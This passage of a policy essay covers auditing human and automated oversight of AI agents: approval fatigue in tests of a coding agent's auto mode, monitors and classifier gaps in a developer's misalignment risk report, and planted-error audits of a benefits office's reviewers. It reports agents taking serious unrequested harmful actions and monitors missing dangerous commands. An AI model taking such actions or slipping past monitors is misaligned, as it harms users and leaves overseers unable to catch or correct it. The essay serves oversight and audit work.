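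Testers stopped 143 (13.6%) of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", although the people who got through 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start.

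Adding a person to the automated check would have helped little in this test. The automated check missed 116 commands, and people stopped only six of those, or about 5%. If what people caught had been unrelated to what the automated check caught, they would have stopped about 16. A deployer that counts human approval and an automated check as two independent safeguards should have to show that they miss different things. People might do better as a second check if they saw only a few difficult requests a day, but that would need to be tested separately.

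The study supported Anthropic's decision, announced at the time, to make auto mode the default for most of its plans. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where destroying a database would not have harmed them, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the automated check blocked safe commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the human detection rate was only 13.6%, so even if the study underestimated it considerably, the human approvals could not be called effective.

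Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the modes for different work.

Even in manual mode, many actions are never shown to a person for approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An inspector therefore needs the settings files and their change history before calculating any rate from the permission requests.

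Auto mode returns control to the person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The inspector should look closely at what people approve after such a handover, because those people are then deciding alone in a session that has already gone wrong several times.

### When a log cannot answer the question

Suppose the inspector wants to know whether anyone could have stopped the benefits agent from making a particular mistake. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report from July, argues that a log can satisfy a legal duty to keep records and still lack the facts needed to determine this. Proof that nobody has altered the log doesn't help if those facts were never recorded.

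Janssen's criterion for yes-or-no findings about specific events has two requirements. The record must link each entry to a legal category, which he calls typing, for example by identifying a change to a database field as a decision about someone's benefit. It must also include the relation the answer depends on, such as who had authority over the agent at that moment. If either is missing, the record may raise a suspicion but can't establish the finding.

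In the benefits office, the log for one case contains three entries. At 14:02:40 the monitor raises an alert about an unusual change in income. At 14:02:55 the agent cuts the applicant's monthly payment from €600 to €200, and the log marks the action as "permitted". At 17:00 the bank receives the payment file. The inspector needs several other facts to find out whether a person could have intervened.

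| Missing fact | Where the inspector might find it |
|---|---|
| Whether a supervisor was on duty | The rota and login records |
| Whether that person's account could stop the agent or restore the payment | The history of user permissions |
| When the alert reached their screen | The messaging system |
| How long stopping the agent takes | A timed demonstration |

Suppose a demonstration shows that stopping the agent takes 25 seconds. The agent cut the payment 15 seconds after the alert, so nobody who waited for the alert could have prevented it. But a supervisor with the right permissions could have restored the payment until 17:00, almost three hours later. If the rota shows that the only supervisor went home at 14:00, no one could have intervened. The agent's log would be the same whether or not a supervisor was on duty.

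The answer also depends on what the inspector counts as the decision. If the agent sent the applicant a letter at 14:03, restoring the payment at 16:00 would protect their income, but only after about two hours of worry.

Janssen applies the argument to the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. A basic log may satisfy part of that duty, but it can't show that people could oversee the system effectively, as Article 14 requires. He doesn't claim the Act prescribes a particular format for records.

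The core of the argument is close to true by definition, since no one can prove a fact from a record that neither contains nor implies it. Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if organisations' records already had both features. He plans to give three expert panels the same cases with different kinds of record and compare their answers, but he hasn't reported any results. A deployer could also keep the missing facts outside the agent's log, in rotas and permission histories with clocks synchronised to the log's, and an inspector could combine these with the log.

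Even a complete record would show only that someone *could* have stepped in. Janssen acknowledges that records can be false and supervisors incompetent. His criterion also excludes statistical questions, such as what share of errors supervisors catch. Answering those questions still requires tests like the one with the dangerous commands.

### What Singapore asks of human checkpoints

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked organisations that deploy agents to audit human oversight regularly but named no indicators. The May version, published after feedback from more than 60 companies, adds override rates, response times and a search for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm.

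The framework accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical decision;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or sending a payment;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's task;
- actions for which the user has asked to be consulted, such as purchases above a certain amount.

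By this standard, the benefits office requires human approval for too few actions. Reviewers approve suspensions, but the agent can cut someone's income by two-thirds without asking. An inspector should judge the list of checkpoints by the harm each action can do, not by what the deployer calls it.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk. For high-risk actions, organisations can require a written justification whether the person approves or rejects, which avoids the one-sided burden in the Polish employment offices. If the approval system fails or no supervisor is reachable, the agent should default to not acting. An inspector can test this in a copy of the system by logging out every supervisor and giving the agent a task that needs approval.

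Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, is one of the framework's case studies. It can read files freely but must ask before editing them, and permission to edit expires at the end of the session. Permission for a shell command can be permanent for a project, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious. It also explains complex commands in plain language. This should help people who can't read the commands, but it makes them dependent on the explanations. An inspector could test this by planting a request whose explanation describes a harmless backup but whose command deletes the data, and checking who notices.

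The framework describes good practice but sets no minimum override rate. Searching for outliers is more problematic, because if nearly everyone approves without looking, the search will flag the few reviewers who read before deciding.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers use agents inside their own companies, and much of the evidence about how they supervise these agents is confidential. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that several kinds of harm would probably be mitigated. An appendix describes the company's monitoring, including automated checks after the fact, software that blocks actions, and reviews of code changes.

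Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and had disclosed it in its work on chemical and biological risks. An inspector should therefore ask for proof that each monitor was running throughout the period, and for a description of what it does.

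In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's unpublished internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions.

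Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed the risk if it had been higher.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report persuaded Jurkovic and colleagues that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have agreed with the public report's conclusion and still trusted the monitoring too much.

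An inspector can separate a deployer's conclusion from the reasons for it. For example, a benefits agent may have caused little harm so far because it handles only simple renewals. If the office then gives it complex claims, that reason no longer applies, and limiting harm depends on the monitoring. The inspector should record which reason supports the finding, so that everyone knows when the finding stops being valid.

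The review provides only limited evidence about oversight, because the reviewers read the company's account of its monitoring but did not test the monitors or the people who follow up alerts. Auditors would call this an inspection of documents without re-performance.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which concerned how much AI was speeding up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive internal data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so we can't tell from them how much the extra access changed METR's view.

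Greater access also didn't make the evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An outside reviewer of a deployer's agents should obtain the same right in writing before seeing any confidential logs.

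## How should the evidence be combined into a finding?

Once an inspector has settled what they may see and publish, they have to choose the order of their methods. The order matters because most methods let staff anticipate the next one. After an interview about payslips, for instance, reviewers will probably open the payslips in every case they handle that week.

### An order of work that limits gaming

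The inspector should begin with evidence that the deployer can no longer change:

1. Obtain the log before announcing a visit. An order for data tells the deployer that a regulator is interested, but not which weeks, cases or reviewers it will examine. If the provider hosts the software, it may be able to supply a second copy.
2. Compute capacity by dividing the paid review hours by the number of cases.
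3. Choose from the log the past cases to decide again and the reviewers to watch and interview. Write down what result would count as a failure, so that nobody can later adjust the standard to fit the results.
4. Visit, without notice if the law allows it. Watch reviewers before interviewing them, because the questions reveal what the inspector is looking for.
5. Re-decide the sample. The experts can start straight after step 3, since reviewers can't improve last month's decisions.
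6. Plant errors, first without warning and then in an announced week. The first set should wait until a fresh copy of the log shows that review times have returned to normal after the visit.
7. Return unannounced if the results conflict.

The finding shouldn't rest only on planted errors. Planting them is the step most exposed to leaks, because someone at the deployer has to help set it up.

### Which conflicts matter most?

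When evidence from different sources conflicts, PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors to do the work needed to resolve the conflict and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Under the same standard, evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. By that reasoning, thirty more interviews wouldn't outweigh a planted-error test that the reviewers failed.

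The inspector should first resolve any conflict between the log and an independent record of the same event, such as a refusal letter that went out before the logged approval, because the capacity calculation, the choice of interviewees and the before-and-after comparisons all depend on the log. A mismatch between two clocks will produce about the same gap in every case, whereas backdating usually affects only some cases.

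Reviewers who do well when they know they are being tested, but badly when they don't know, are able to do the job but normally don't do it.

Reviewers sometimes catch most planted errors but few of the real errors that experts find in past cases. The planted errors may be too obvious, or the fictional files may contain documents that real files lack. The inspector should then rely on the results from the real cases and redesign the planted-error test.

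Conflicts between interviews and records are usually easier to settle, because the inspector can look for another record. This is harder when a reviewer describes pressure that appears nowhere in writing, since a manager can give an instruction aloud. The pressure's effects may still show up in rotas or call records.

Some evidence will probably still conflict with the final finding. The 2010 edition of Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* refers to a rule that auditors must document information inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter. An inspector who does the same makes the finding easier to defend on appeal.

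### The finding for the 20,000-case office

The table shows the results for the office that reviews 20,000 recommendations a month, and some details the inspector collected while checking the office's explanations.

| Method | Result | Innocent explanation | Does another method remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 94 paid seconds a case | Most cases are easy | Largely: reviewers had decided 12 of the 14 cases with missed errors in under 15 seconds |
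| Review times in the log | Median of 11 seconds, 70 hours in total | Reviewers read the files in another program first | Yes: access records show that they opened the payslips in only 4% of cases |
| Override rate | 0.6% | The system is almost always right | Yes: experts found 15 wrong recommendations in 300 |
| Interviews | Reviewers say team leaders send them to answer phones during review hours | Staff with a grievance exaggerate | Yes: the phone system recorded 430 hours of calls under their logins that month |
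| Observed sessions | Six minutes a case, and a median of 12 seconds the next day | Thinking aloud slowed them down | Yes: they still took three minutes when working in silence |
| Re-performance | Reviewers caught 1 of 15 errors | Fifteen errors are too few to judge by | Yes: they caught only 4 of 40 planted errors in an ordinary week |
| Planted errors, unannounced | 4 of 40 caught | The errors were too hard to spot | Yes: they caught 31 of 40 similar errors when warned |
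| Planted errors, announced | 31 of 40 caught | Reviewers rejected almost everything that week | Yes: experts checked 50 of the week's other overrides and agreed with 45 |

The announced week is the most useful for choosing a remedy. Managers kept the usual ten reviewers off the phones, and the log shows 230 hours of review for about 4,600 cases, or three minutes per case. At that pace the reviewers caught 78% of the planted errors, so the finding concerns workload, not training.

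Spending three minutes on each case would take 1,000 hours a month. The office pays for 520 hours of review and uses about 70 of them. Keeping reviewers off the phones is the obvious first step, but the office would still have to nearly double its paid hours or halve the number of cases that need review.

The reviewers' improvement in the announced week could have come from having more time or from knowing about the test. To test the effect of time alone, the inspector can keep one team off the phones for two weeks and plant errors without warning. If the detection rate stays near 10%, extra time isn't enough by itself, and the inspector should look at the targets and at what happens to people who override the system.

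### If the reviewers are diligent but ineffective

Suppose instead that the office pays for 2,000 hours a month and the log shows about six minutes a case every week, whether or not anyone is watching. The experts again find 15 errors, one of which reviewers had caught. Reviewers catch 5 of 40 planted errors in the unannounced week and 6 of 40 in the announced week.

The warning made almost no difference, so more time or stronger incentives probably wouldn't either. If the experts relied on payslips in 11 of the 14 cases with missed errors, and reviewers can't open the database that holds the payslips, the likely remedy is to give reviewers access to it.

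The inspector can test this remedy before ordering it by planting another 40 errors and attaching the payslips to half of the files. If reviewers still miss the errors in those files, the inspector can have them decide some similar cases without seeing the system's recommendation. If they do well, that would suggest the recommendation is misleading them, as one seems to have misled some physicians in the heart-sound experiment. Poor results would point to a lack of skill, and training would be worth trying. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, similarly measures reviewers' competence by the share of planted faults they catch without help.

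### Who has to prove what?

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles. A deployer is usually the controller for the decisions it makes with AI, so if it claims that a person was meaningfully involved, it has to show this. The inspector doesn't have to prove that nobody was. This is largely why Uber lost its case in Amsterdam.

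An inspector who accuses managers of coaching staff or backdating reviews does need evidence beyond missing records. A fine also requires fault. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (December 2023) that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. In the 20,000-case office, an email in which a manager discussed the 11-second median months before the audit would help establish negligence.

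Deployers should also have to support their innocent explanations. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14*, auditors should corroborate management's explanations of significant unusual items, and do further work if an answer is implausible, imprecise or inconsistent with other evidence. An office that says most of its cases are easy should be able to say which ones and how it identifies them.

A deployer doesn't have to prove a detection rate to stay outside Article 22, but its own risk assessment may assume that reviewers will catch most errors. *READY or Not* (2026), on the reliability of AI agents in companies, treats reviewers' success rate as either a measured quantity or an explicit assumption. An inspector can ask the deployer whether its rate was measured or assumed, and whether the assessment would still hold if reviewers caught only 10% of errors.

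Authorities may face a heavier burden under the AI Act. Providers must demonstrate on request that a high-risk system conforms, but Article 26 places no equally general duty on deployers. Once the oversight duties apply, an authority that wants to act against a deployer will probably need its own test results.

### Grading the finding

*Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance*, published by the FDA, defines the three classes the agency uses for inspections of drug factories. The last column below adapts these classes to AI oversight.

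| FDA class | Meaning for a factory | Possible meaning for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | The factory is in an acceptable state of compliance | Reviewers examine cases, can change outcomes, and catch the share of errors that the deployer or regulator set in advance |
| Voluntary action indicated | Inspectors found objectionable conditions, but the company can correct them itself | Review falls short, and the deployer has a credible plan, a deadline and a date for a new test |
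| Official action indicated | The factory is in an unacceptable state of compliance | Oversight exists only on paper, staff falsified records, or an earlier plan failed |

Two features of the FDA's procedure are worth copying. First, the investigator only proposes a class, and an FDA centre or compliance unit makes the final decision. This should make it harder for a deployer to win leniency by charming the on-site inspector. Second, each project area within an inspection gets its own class, according to the FDA's *Inspections Database Frequently Asked Questions*. To keep good oversight of trivial decisions from hiding bad oversight of serious ones, a benefits office could similarly get one grade for refusals and another for changes of address.

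The middle class of findings has a weakness, because it depends partly on the company's promises. Intas promised improvements after its 2022 inspection and received another warning letter in 2026. For AI oversight, a promise should count only if the deployer also agrees to a new planted-error test.

On this scale, the click-through version of the 20,000-case office belongs in the lowest class. The diligent version is harder to classify. It lets through about as many wrong decisions, and the reviewer's effort doesn't help an applicant who wrongly loses a benefit. A higher class is reasonable only if the office can open the payslip database within weeks. If that would take a year, the inspector should put this version in the lowest class too, or require the office to stop acting on the system's refusals in the meantime.

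There is no agreed minimum detection rate, so the line between the classes is partly a matter of judgment. The report should therefore give the measured rate and its range alongside the grade.

### A smaller audit for a smaller deployer

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that smaller institutions and lower-risk uses may need only some of its practices. Langer and colleagues also point out that small businesses often can't afford a compliance department for AI, and that uncertainty about the rules may discourage them from using AI.

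The table compares the audit of the 20,000-case office with an audit of a firm that has two reviewers and 400 cases a month. The figures are rough estimates, except for the experts' 200 hours of re-performance at the large office.

| Work | Large office, person-days | Small firm, person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Log and capacity | 6 | 1 |
| Interviews and observed sessions | 6 | 1 |
| Re-performance | 27 (300 cases, two experts) | 1 (20 cases, one expert) |
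| Planted errors | 10 (80 errors) | 1 (10 errors) |
| Resolving conflicts and writing the report | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 55 | 5 |

Ten planted errors are enough to identify very good or very bad review. Reviewers who normally catch half of such errors would catch at most one of the ten only about 1% of the time. If reviewers catch all ten, the inspector can be 95% confident that they normally catch at least 74%. A score of five is consistent with any rate from 19% to 81%, so the inspector would have to plant more errors.

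If 5% of recommendations are wrong, 20 past cases will contain only about one error, so the expert should pick the riskiest cases, such as refusals that took a few seconds, and use them to learn what reviewers need to see. Under AS 1105, auditors can't project results from hand-picked items to the rest, so the inspector shouldn't turn these 20 cases into an error rate.

Simple rules are also unreliable when a reviewer has handled few cases. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That rule is fair for a reviewer with thousands of cases. But if 5% of recommendations are wrong, even a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors has about a one in five chance of finding nothing to override in 40 cases.

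Size shouldn't be the only consideration. A two-person clinic that uses AI to read cancer scans needs a more thorough audit than a bank that uses it to sort its post.

### Does testing harm reviewers or cost too much?

Reviewers may reasonably feel that planted errors and timed sessions are a way to catch them out. A manager could use the results to dismiss the slowest caseworker, and reviewers who fear this may become less candid, as the Dutch data protection authority warns. Reporting results by team, banning their use for discipline and talking to the works council early reduce the risk. These measures can't remove the risk in a team of two, because each reviewer will know who missed the errors.

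But many reviewers are already monitored for speed. In the click-through office, managers count cases but not errors, so a careful caseworker looks slow. The FSB's draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. An audit can also protect staff by showing that the caseload caused the missed errors. The inspector doesn't need webcams or keystroke records for any of this.

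The cost objection is stronger. Langer and colleagues warn that empirical tests could place an undue burden on companies. If a day's work costs €800, the audit of the large office costs €44,000. That office makes about 11,000 wrong decisions a year, so the audit costs about €4 per wrong decision. But an audit only identifies the problem, and 480 more review hours a month will cost far more than the audit.

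Inspectors can save money by stopping early when the result is already clear. If the log shows that reviewers approved 40-page files in ten seconds and never opened them elsewhere, inspectors can report paper oversight after a few days. But a favourable finding always needs a test of whether reviewers catch errors. For low-stakes uses, the regulator can reasonably skip that test and make no claim about whether the oversight works.

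### Should regulators judge outcomes and accountability instead?

Bank of England and FSB executives considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026). They wanted institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. In June, the Bank's deputy governor added in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that relying on a person to approve every action of an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic", and that better accountability frameworks may be needed.

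*READY or Not* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of the 2025 expert seminar on oversight, calls oversight effective if it reduces harm, including harm that the human intervention itself introduces. Under that definition, a diligent reviewer who makes decisions worse does not provide effective oversight.

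But a regulator who judges outcomes still has to find out what they are. Complaints are a poor guide, partly because people may fear the consequences of objecting, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. Someone has to decide a sample of cases again, which is already the most expensive part of the audit. In the 20,000-case office, this would show that 4.7% of final decisions are wrong, but not whether reviewers would notice if an update doubled the system's error rate next month. Some outcomes are also never known, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

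Britain's rules for senior managers in finance hold a named person accountable for outcomes in their area, however the firm produces them. Loftus, in the opinion article *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*, argues that it is less clear how this person can meet that duty when an AI system behaves in unfamiliar ways. A manager who tells the board that staff check every refusal needs to know whether those staff catch 10% of the errors or 80%. Without that figure, the manager has little chance of preventing a failure, but the regulator can still punish them after it happens.

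The FSB also still supports human checks. In its June draft, it asked institutions to assess whether their overseers are effective and to investigate people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations. The final version in October called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Neither version is binding or changes Article 22 of the GDPR, under which human involvement still matters.

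The regulators' argument is most convincing where no one could review the decision in time, such as when software must block a card payment within a second. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that if a competent reviewer needs more time than the decision allows, the machine should act within preset limits instead of waiting for approval. The accountable manager should then have to show who set those limits, how often the system is wrong within them, and how quickly someone can stop it. A benefits office that takes several days to refuse a claim has time for a proper review, so the argument does not excuse an 11-second one.
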